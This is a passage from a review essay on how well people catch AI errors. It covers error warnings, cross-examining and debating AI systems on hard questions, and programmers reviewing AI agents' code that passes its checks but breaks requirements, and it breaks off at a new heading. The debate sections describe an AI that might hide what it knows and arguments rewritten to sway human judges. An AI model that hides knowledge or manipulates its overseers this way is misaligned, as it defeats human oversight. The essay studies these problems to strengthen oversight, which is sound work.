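A warning is the easiest way to tell supervisors that a system sometimes fails, even if they don't know when it will. Many chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Newer experiments have had more mixed results. Whether a warning helps seems to depend on whether people can check the output themselves and know what to look for.

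### A biased medical AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample had dark and light cells, and participants called it positive or negative according to which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI recommended an answer. It was right on 50 of them and wrong on all ten that had one particular mixture of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

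The warnings appeared once, before the task. In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a third nothing about accuracy. In the second experiment, 198 people read that such systems can help reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

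The table shows how often people misclassified the mixture that the AI always got wrong.

| | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no accuracy given | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
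| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

While the AI was present, the general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it reduced them by only three points, which was not significant. The average reduction across the two experiments was about eight points. In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the phase with the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their results slightly favor this, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups never differed significantly.

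The evidence that warnings stop people from carrying the AI's bias into later decisions is also mixed. In the first experiment, the groups no longer differed significantly once the AI was off. In the second, the benefit of the warning showed no sign of fading. In the third, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected them, but the difference between warned and unwarned people (15% against 24%) was not significant. The last 25 samples also included some with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, warned people followed the AI's bias on these about as often as everyone else.

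Most people already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed some. On average they put its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%, but they still followed the AI on the difficult mixture.

In the second experiment, where the warning worked, warned people rejected 83% of the AI's wrong recommendations and unwarned people rejected about 70%. On equally close mixtures where the AI was right, both groups rejected about 6% of its recommendations. Treating these as catches and false alarms gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it, and a criterion of 0.3 with it and 0.5 without. These rough figures, calculated from group averages, suggest that warned people both looked at the cells more carefully and objected more readily. Looking carefully was enough to catch the AI's errors in this task, since people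 working without the AI were almost always right.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, got a different result with a harder task. They had 131 people in Germany classify 216 images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%.

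All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. One group also read that the AI's errors can be obvious to humans, that intuition is useful for spotting them, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical instruction did not help overall. The advice raised d', a measure of how well people classified the images, by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and was not clearly better protected from wrong advice. But it did not cope worse as the advice deteriorated. Its d' fell from 2.0 to 1.4, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.3.

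That d' measures how well people judged the images, not how well they caught the AI's errors. We can calculate error detection from the study's acceptance rates if we count any final answer that contradicted the advice as a rejection. The sceptical group rejected 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of correct advice, and the other group rejected 54.0% and 14.1%. The instruction therefore changed neither sensitivity nor the criterion by much. Sensitivity was about 1.2 in both groups, and the criterion was 0.45 with the sceptical instruction and 0.49 without it.

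There are several likely reasons. The comparison group had also read that errors might occur, so the study tested the effect of encouraging extra scepticism rather than the effect of giving any warning at all. The images were also hard. Working alone, people had an average d' of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct, so a second look would often not have helped, and advice to trust their intuition would not have been much use. Finally, the AI made its errors at random, whereas the medical AI always failed on the same mixture.

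Peters and Scharlau liken these warnings to the notices on chatbots, for which they also find mixed evidence. In one study they cite, a notice shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to the chatbot's answers. In another, a notice that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance. A reminder at the moment of decision may work better than an instruction people read an hour earlier, but the two studies also used different tasks.

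### More checking without better choices

Warnings can also change what people do without improving the result. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 93 people, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise.

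One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read only about how the dashboard worked.

For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. But they did not choose significantly more of the right applicants for either job. Out of 5, they averaged 4.39 for the first job, compared with 4.10 in the control group, and 4.39 for the second, compared with 4.46. These scores left little room to improve, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Telling people about their legal responsibility changed neither how much they checked nor whom they chose.

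The planted errors could be found only on the pages about qualifications and experience, but the warned group did some of its extra checking elsewhere. For the second job, it spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personalities. An instruction to check "all relevant information" gave people no reason to prefer one page to another.

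Warned people also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7. This may be less worrying than it looks, because the higher score partly reflects that they had checked more. Two of the four questions were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

### Practising on real failures

People may take an automated system's failures more seriously once they have seen one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid could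 fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only read the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. The study was very small, and the percentages seem to be eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute easily to chance.

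Practice with misses did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, split about equally between the groups. Those who had practised with misses checked the gauges more often while the aid was silent, but they verified its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not check more when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned about the particular failure they had seen rather than becoming suspicious of the whole system.

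Practice can backfire if the failures have no recognisable form. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Participants judged two sets of ten reviews. In between, most of them practised "debugging" the AI on eight others, four of which it had got wrong. They corrected which words the AI had highlighted as evidence, said whether its verdict was right, and then saw the answers.

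After this practice, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. People became more reluctant to follow good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also got no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 61% of the time, compared with 64% before. Nor did they get better at estimating the AI's accuracy. Participants on the whole put it at about 58%.

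The debugging exercise may not explain all of the drop in reliance. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how their reliance changed, so fatigue could explain part of the drop. The exercise also showed people an AI that was wrong half the time, and anyone who thought this was typical had good reason to rely on it less. The spacecraft training gave a fairer picture of the system, which missed two of ten faults. The students also knew which gauges would reveal a fault, whereas nothing in a hotel review reliably shows that the AI has misjudged it.

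### Naming the kind of error

None of these experiments compared a general warning with one that named the kind of error, so the case for naming it is an inference from how the other remedies worked. Suppose a program has produced 1,000 repair estimates, 50 of them wrong, and a claims handler has time to examine 100 properly. If the handler knows only that the program makes mistakes and picks files at random, about five of the 100 will be wrong. A handler who knows that the program misses damage hidden under bumpers can instead examine the files for cars hit from behind. If there are 100 of those and they include 40 of the wrong estimates, the same effort covers 40 errors. Knowing to look under the bumper also makes the handler more likely to recognise each error.

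General suspicion mostly lowers the criterion, making people readier to report an error, unless it also makes them look at evidence they can already judge, as it may have with the tissue samples. Naming the error should also raise sensitivity, their ability to tell errors from correct outputs, because they know where to look. Without that information, people can check the wrong place, as the recruiters did when they read the wrong pages. The closest example of a named warning is the red message about unusual rooms in the apartment experiments, but it appeared only beside the odd cases. Researchers could test this directly with the medical task by telling some people that AI systems make mistakes, and others that this one is unreliable when the two colours are nearly balanced.

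A display can also direct attention to the evidence. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, asked 187 people to check details that an AI had copied from five CVs. People found 88% of the errors with a plain display and 93% when colours and lines linked each detail to its place in the CV. That display also showed the AI's confidence, which was low only for wrong details, so the confidence ratings alone may have revealed the errors. People found 94% of the errors when there were 20 and 88% when there were five. With five errors, presenting the details in small batches raised the share found from 84% to 91%. The study did not report false alarms, so people may only have been more willing to call details wrong. In later experiments, reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), the same team found that both the design of the display and information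 given before the task affected error detection.

A warning that names one kind of error can lead people to overlook others. The claims handler who examines only cars hit from behind will miss the other ten wrong estimates, just as the students who had practised with misses still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function a system performs. General warnings can also do harm, by making people doubt a system that works well. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

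## Judging answers from an AI that knows more than the reviewer

Vicente and Matute's participants could catch the medical AI's errors by looking carefully at the cells. Reviewers who know less than the AI may look just as carefully and still miss its errors. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to help people evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves, often with an AI's help. They usually test a method by giving people questions that are too hard for them but have known answers.

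In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question an AI about difficult multiple-choice questions. These people scored higher than the AI alone or people without it, and Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the AI had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* and proposed a simpler explanation.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

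Some of the questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who got these right had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who got them wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. The other questions were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, so people could not have known the answers. On these, conversation length made no difference.

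This evidence is circumstantial. Hard questions probably lead people both to ask more and to make more mistakes, whatever their strategy. But the shortcut could certainly produce the result that Bowman and colleagues found. Let k be the share of questions a person knows, h the person's accuracy on those, and m the AI's accuracy. If the AI is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't, then

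accuracy of the pair = k × h + (1 − k) × m

gain over the AI alone = k × (h − m)

Suppose someone relies on their own answers for the 40% of questions they know, getting 95% of those right, and accepts the AI's answers on the rest. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the pair scores 0.38 + 0.42 = 80%, ten points better than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 97%, the pair scores 0.38 + 0.582 = 96.2%, slightly worse than the AI alone, because the person is overruling a system that is more accurate even on familiar questions. These figures assume that the AI is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. If it were right on 94% of the familiar questions and 99% of the others, it would still score 97% overall, but the pair would score 97.4%.

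The ten-point gain with the weaker AI comes entirely from the 40 questions, out of 100, that the person could have answered without help. The AI gets 18 of the 60 unfamiliar questions wrong, and the person accepts all 18 wrong answers. The gain is therefore no evidence that the person can detect errors beyond their own knowledge. If an experiment reports only the pair's overall accuracy, readers cannot distinguish this shortcut from real checking.

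### Questioning the AI about unfamiliar subjects

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on their own, then discussed each question with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5. The researchers had collected the AI's initial answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

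Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% accuracy of the AI's initial answers. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. The arguments did help when the AI's initial answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs a further test.

People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong (38%), and in about 82% of the cases where it was right. If we treat these figures as rejecting 38% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, we can estimate people's sensitivity to errors (d′) at only about 0.6.

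Even some of those 72 successes did not really involve catching an error. In 20 of them, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the AI's replies, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions doesn't work on an AI that makes the same mistake every time.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

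The second experiment gave people much more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each possible answer was right, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

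Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Experts later judged that only 39% of the research questions on GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers and 6 for those who also had the research questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with the AI, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show that the AI lowered good researchers' scores, but we would expect the narrow range of scores among people with the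 AI if most of them adopted its answers.

After doing their own research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, which may also have affected the *Golden Balls* viewers who saw a flag before the clip. When participants found no evidence against the AI's answer, they often took that as support for it. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes one participant who found nothing against a wrong answer: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

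A reviewer can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds no evidence against it. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a search would find contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the search finds none, the reviewer should become 80% sure. If it finds some, the reviewer's confidence should drop to 33%. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%, but in the experiment it rose.

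People probably gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, though they may also have started out trusting GPT-4 less than its record justified. The last 39 participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for almost every correct answer.

### Fluency as a cue

People who can't tell whether an answer is true may judge it by how well it reads. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They tended to prefer long, fluent answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. They also confused criteria they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness and depth, and seemed to rely on an overall impression.

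In the last round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then described changes that UNESCO had supposedly made. None of the evaluators reported the problem.

The study is better evidence of how fluency might mislead people than of how often it does. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and nobody varied an answer's fluency without changing its content. Oliveira and colleagues do cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which longer answers made people more confident even when they were less accurate. Fluency may once have been a useful cue, since people who write clearly about a subject often know it well, but a language model can write just as fluently about a charter that does not exist.

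### Hearing both sides

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that while an AI critic called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

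In a debate, two AIs defend opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 judgments by people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser assigned to defend either the true or the false statement.

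Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had earlier made a similar comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played either both debaters or the single adviser, and participants could ask questions.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
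| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved people's judgments in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine percentage points more accurate than the adviser group. Judging from the reported percentages, each group seems to have had fewer than 100 people, so this gap could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues found stronger evidence, a ten-point difference over 896 sessions.

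By my calculation from the detailed results, people rejected 37% of the single adviser's wrong positions and 16% of its right ones, a sensitivity of about 0.7. These rates are close to those for people questioning GPT-3.5. The adviser was wrong in about half of the sessions, so people needed too much evidence before rejecting its position. But even with the best threshold for rejecting it, people with that sensitivity would have been right only about 63% of the time. With debate, they were right 70% of the time, so debate seems to have helped them tell true claims from false ones.

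Carro and colleagues also found that people who had read a debate were more accurate when they were more confident. Overall, 61% of their judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This may be why weighting votes by confidence worked well. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before their final answer did not improve accuracy.

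It is easy to improve on a single adviser that argues for a false answer half of the time, so Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder comparison, with an AI that gives the answer it considers best. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, several weaker models answered the same questions without a debate and were right about 85% to 93% of the time. People would therefore have scored much higher by accepting the answers of one of those models. Debate is meant for situations where people cannot safely do that, because the AI might be hiding what it knows or be wrong in ways they can't check. The experiments show that debate can help people who lack a trustworthy answer, but they don't show that it lets people catch the occasional mistakes of an AI that is nearly always right.

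Misleading presentation can also sway people who judge a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading an AI debate about two suspects. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, greater length or an early piece of information to anchor on. They did this equally often for the true side and the false side.

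Rewriting one side's arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own, though their estimated effects were similar. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so their effect may not be due to length alone. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary variations in style may matter less. A shift of this size could still cancel much of the benefit Carro and colleagues found if only the side defending the false answer used such techniques.

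### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind reversed the answer-or-defer shortcut by having an AI fact-checker decide most cases and send people the ones it was unsure about. They tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI fact-checker correctly judged the accuracy of 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

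The researchers then tested different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Individuals did best when they saw the AI's search results and quotations from sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no apparent harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. A short debate between two AI fact-checkers made no significant difference.

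With the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. That is better than the answer-or-defer shortcut could guarantee, because the result came from cases that were difficult for the AI and that people could investigate. Some of the last two percentage points may have come from practice, since people rated the sentences with evidence after those without it. In a further round, more experienced people had become so much better at working alone that the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

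## Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out the steps needed to reach a goal set by a person, such as editing files, running code or using websites. It returns finished work, often with a long record of the steps it took. A reviewer has more to check than a single answer, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Programmers should be among the people best able to review this work, because they can read the code an agent writes and test it on their own examples.

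### Code that passes its checks but is wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six short tasks, such as adding up what members owed or listing who had attended a class, and an AI agent wrote the code. The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code, which was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault, such as returning an empty result, and failed the automatic checks that came with the task. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but still passed the checks.

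Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They could move on only when the checks passed. The instructions explained that the checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Even so, participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (The result of one further task is missing.)

| Task | What the agent's code got wrong | Defects resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
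|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
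| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Familiarity may partly explain why some defects were caught more often than others, as it did with the faulty calculator. People know that a refund reduces a bill, so a total that ignores one looks wrong. Whether a class that ends at ten o'clock overlaps with one that starts at ten is a matter of convention, and a programmer who has not thought about it will not notice anything odd when the two are merged.

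Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often hand work to agents do not seem to have learned to review it better.

### Passing checks as a cue

In this experiment, correct and silently defective first versions both passed the checks, so a pass could not help anyone tell them apart. Half of the first versions that passed were wrong. Participants did not know that figure, but they knew the checks were incomplete, and some still treated a pass as proof. One said of the test cases and the supplied checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

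The shortcut makes more sense in ordinary work. Suppose that 20% of an agent's programs are wrong, and that a set of tests catches 70% of the wrong programs and never fails a correct one. Of 1,000 programs, 860 will pass, and 60 of those will be wrong. A pass therefore cuts the risk of error from 20% to 7%, a useful reduction for a few seconds' work. Running the same tests again won't catch the remaining 60, so the reviewer needs a different kind of check to find them.

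The experiment's rules may have strengthened the cue. Participants had to get a pass before handing in their work, so a pass also meant they could stop. The instruction about the checks' limits, like a general warning about AI errors, did not specify where to look.

Experienced developers use the same shortcut at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, including 12 from the large technology company where the researchers worked. Many relied on test results instead of reading the code. One found it easier to look at the results, see that something was failing and ask for another attempt than to go through the code. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the customer wanted.

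That argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. Someone who forgets about refunds won't test them. Some of the developers also had the agent write the tests, and an agent that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe three other shortcuts. Developers judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. When the work involved a programming language or library they did not know, they trusted the agent because they could not judge the work themselves. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but this check fails if both agents make the same mistake.

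Few of the developers watched an agent while it worked. The few who did took an unusually long run or a long conversation as a sign that it had gone wrong. The developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which may be why watching seemed unnecessary. The interviews cannot show how often these shortcuts led developers to miss an error, but they suggest that the laboratory participants' trust in passing checks was not just a result of an artificial task.

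### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used screen recordings, messages to the agent and test runs to trace each review of a silent defect. Their example is the billing task, in which the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's program also ignored refunds, so it gave a total of $40 instead of zero for a member who had paid $40 and received a $40 refund.

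To catch the defect, a reviewer first had to go beyond the supplied checks. Most did, but many of their extra checks were generic. They reran the example from the task brief or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for, and neither would necessarily expose the defect.

A more careful reviewer might have tested a requirement from the brief. But a test with a cancelled charge would have passed, because the program handled cancellations correctly. The reviewer needed to test a refund, preferably one equal to the original charge, so that any result other than zero would stand out. The reviewer would still have had to recognise that $40 was wrong, correct the code and run the test again. Someone who read the code closely could have found the error without the test.

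Across all six tasks, the 43 unresolved defects divide up as follows.

| Where the review stopped | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made only generic extra checks | 23 |
| Tested a requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

The main difficulty was thinking of the right test. In 34 of the 43 cases, the reviewer never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. When reviewers produced such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. The 39% counts only the defects that participants resolved, and the last row shows that they detected slightly more.

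These counts depend on how the researchers interpreted each person's behavior. A second researcher classified a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. Silent reading is also hard to classify, because someone who studies the code for three minutes and misses the defect leaves the same record as someone who just stares at it.

Participants improved with practice. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. They made extra checks at nearly the same rate in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of the time), but the checks were more often relevant in the second, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. One, surprised to have failed a task that had seemed to go well, began to suspect a trap in the questions. The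 improvement fits the finding that engineering students monitored a spacecraft's life-support system better after practising on real failures. However, everyone saw their results, so the improvement could also have come from growing used to the tasks.

### Confidence and time spent

After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.3 when they had resolved the defect and 4.1 when they had not, so the ratings were almost useless for judging whether the code was ready. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on the tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

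Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this rating was more informative. It averaged 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they resolved. But people used the scale differently, so a high rating was meaningful only in comparison with the same person's other ratings. People who always rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than people who never rated themselves that way.

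Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, which was the clearest difference. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

Part of the five-minute gap is time spent repairing and retesting the code, so the gap overstates how much longer people spent looking for defects. Tasks that took longer also did not have better results. The billing task took the least time, 6.1 minutes on average, and had the most resolved defects, while the class-times task took 8.7 minutes and had the fewest. Telling reviewers to spend twice as long would probably achieve little if they spent the extra time on more generic checks.

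A second experiment found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy, without the complication of repairs. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions and assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result meets a required condition and raises an error if it does not. Some researchers hope people can review a few assertions instead of a whole program, but this works only if reviewers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

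The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Those rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, so the programmers were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and somewhat reluctant to object. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. For correct assertions, right and wrong judgements took about the same time. More experienced programmers were no more accurate, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

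The hardest example involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect assertion failed only if a shared item appeared more than once in the first list, so reviewers had to think of an unusual input to expose the problem, as with the silent defects.

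Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they reviewed assertions. Most compared the assertion with the function's description, one clause at a time. This helps reviewers notice a missing requirement, such as that the inputs must be whole numbers, but it helps less when every requirement seems to be there and the logic is slightly wrong. In 12 of their 50 reviews, the programmers relied at least partly on intuition, and seven of those 12 judgements were wrong.

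Plain-English explanations did not make the programmers in the main experiment more accurate overall. They judged 54% of assertions correctly when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, compared with 63% with no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but they did significantly worse with incomplete explanations than with accurate ones. Incomplete explanations also made them more confident than no explanation did, perhaps because a simplified account is easy to follow.

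### After a visible failure

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said that an obvious mistake had made them more careful. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The experiment offered some evidence of how long such an effect lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between.

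The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people alert and that a single success may be enough to make them complacent again. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjustment for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Fading alertness also does not explain why the rate fell as low as 9%. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round, participants resolved 14 of 36 (39%), so if alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level. The 39% is itself an imperfect baseline, because each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds and had already seen a visible failure by the second round. The six people may also simply have been weaker reviewers. A larger experiment could settle whether fading alertness is the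 cause by randomly varying the number of correct tasks between the failure and the silent defect.

### Displaying an agent's steps

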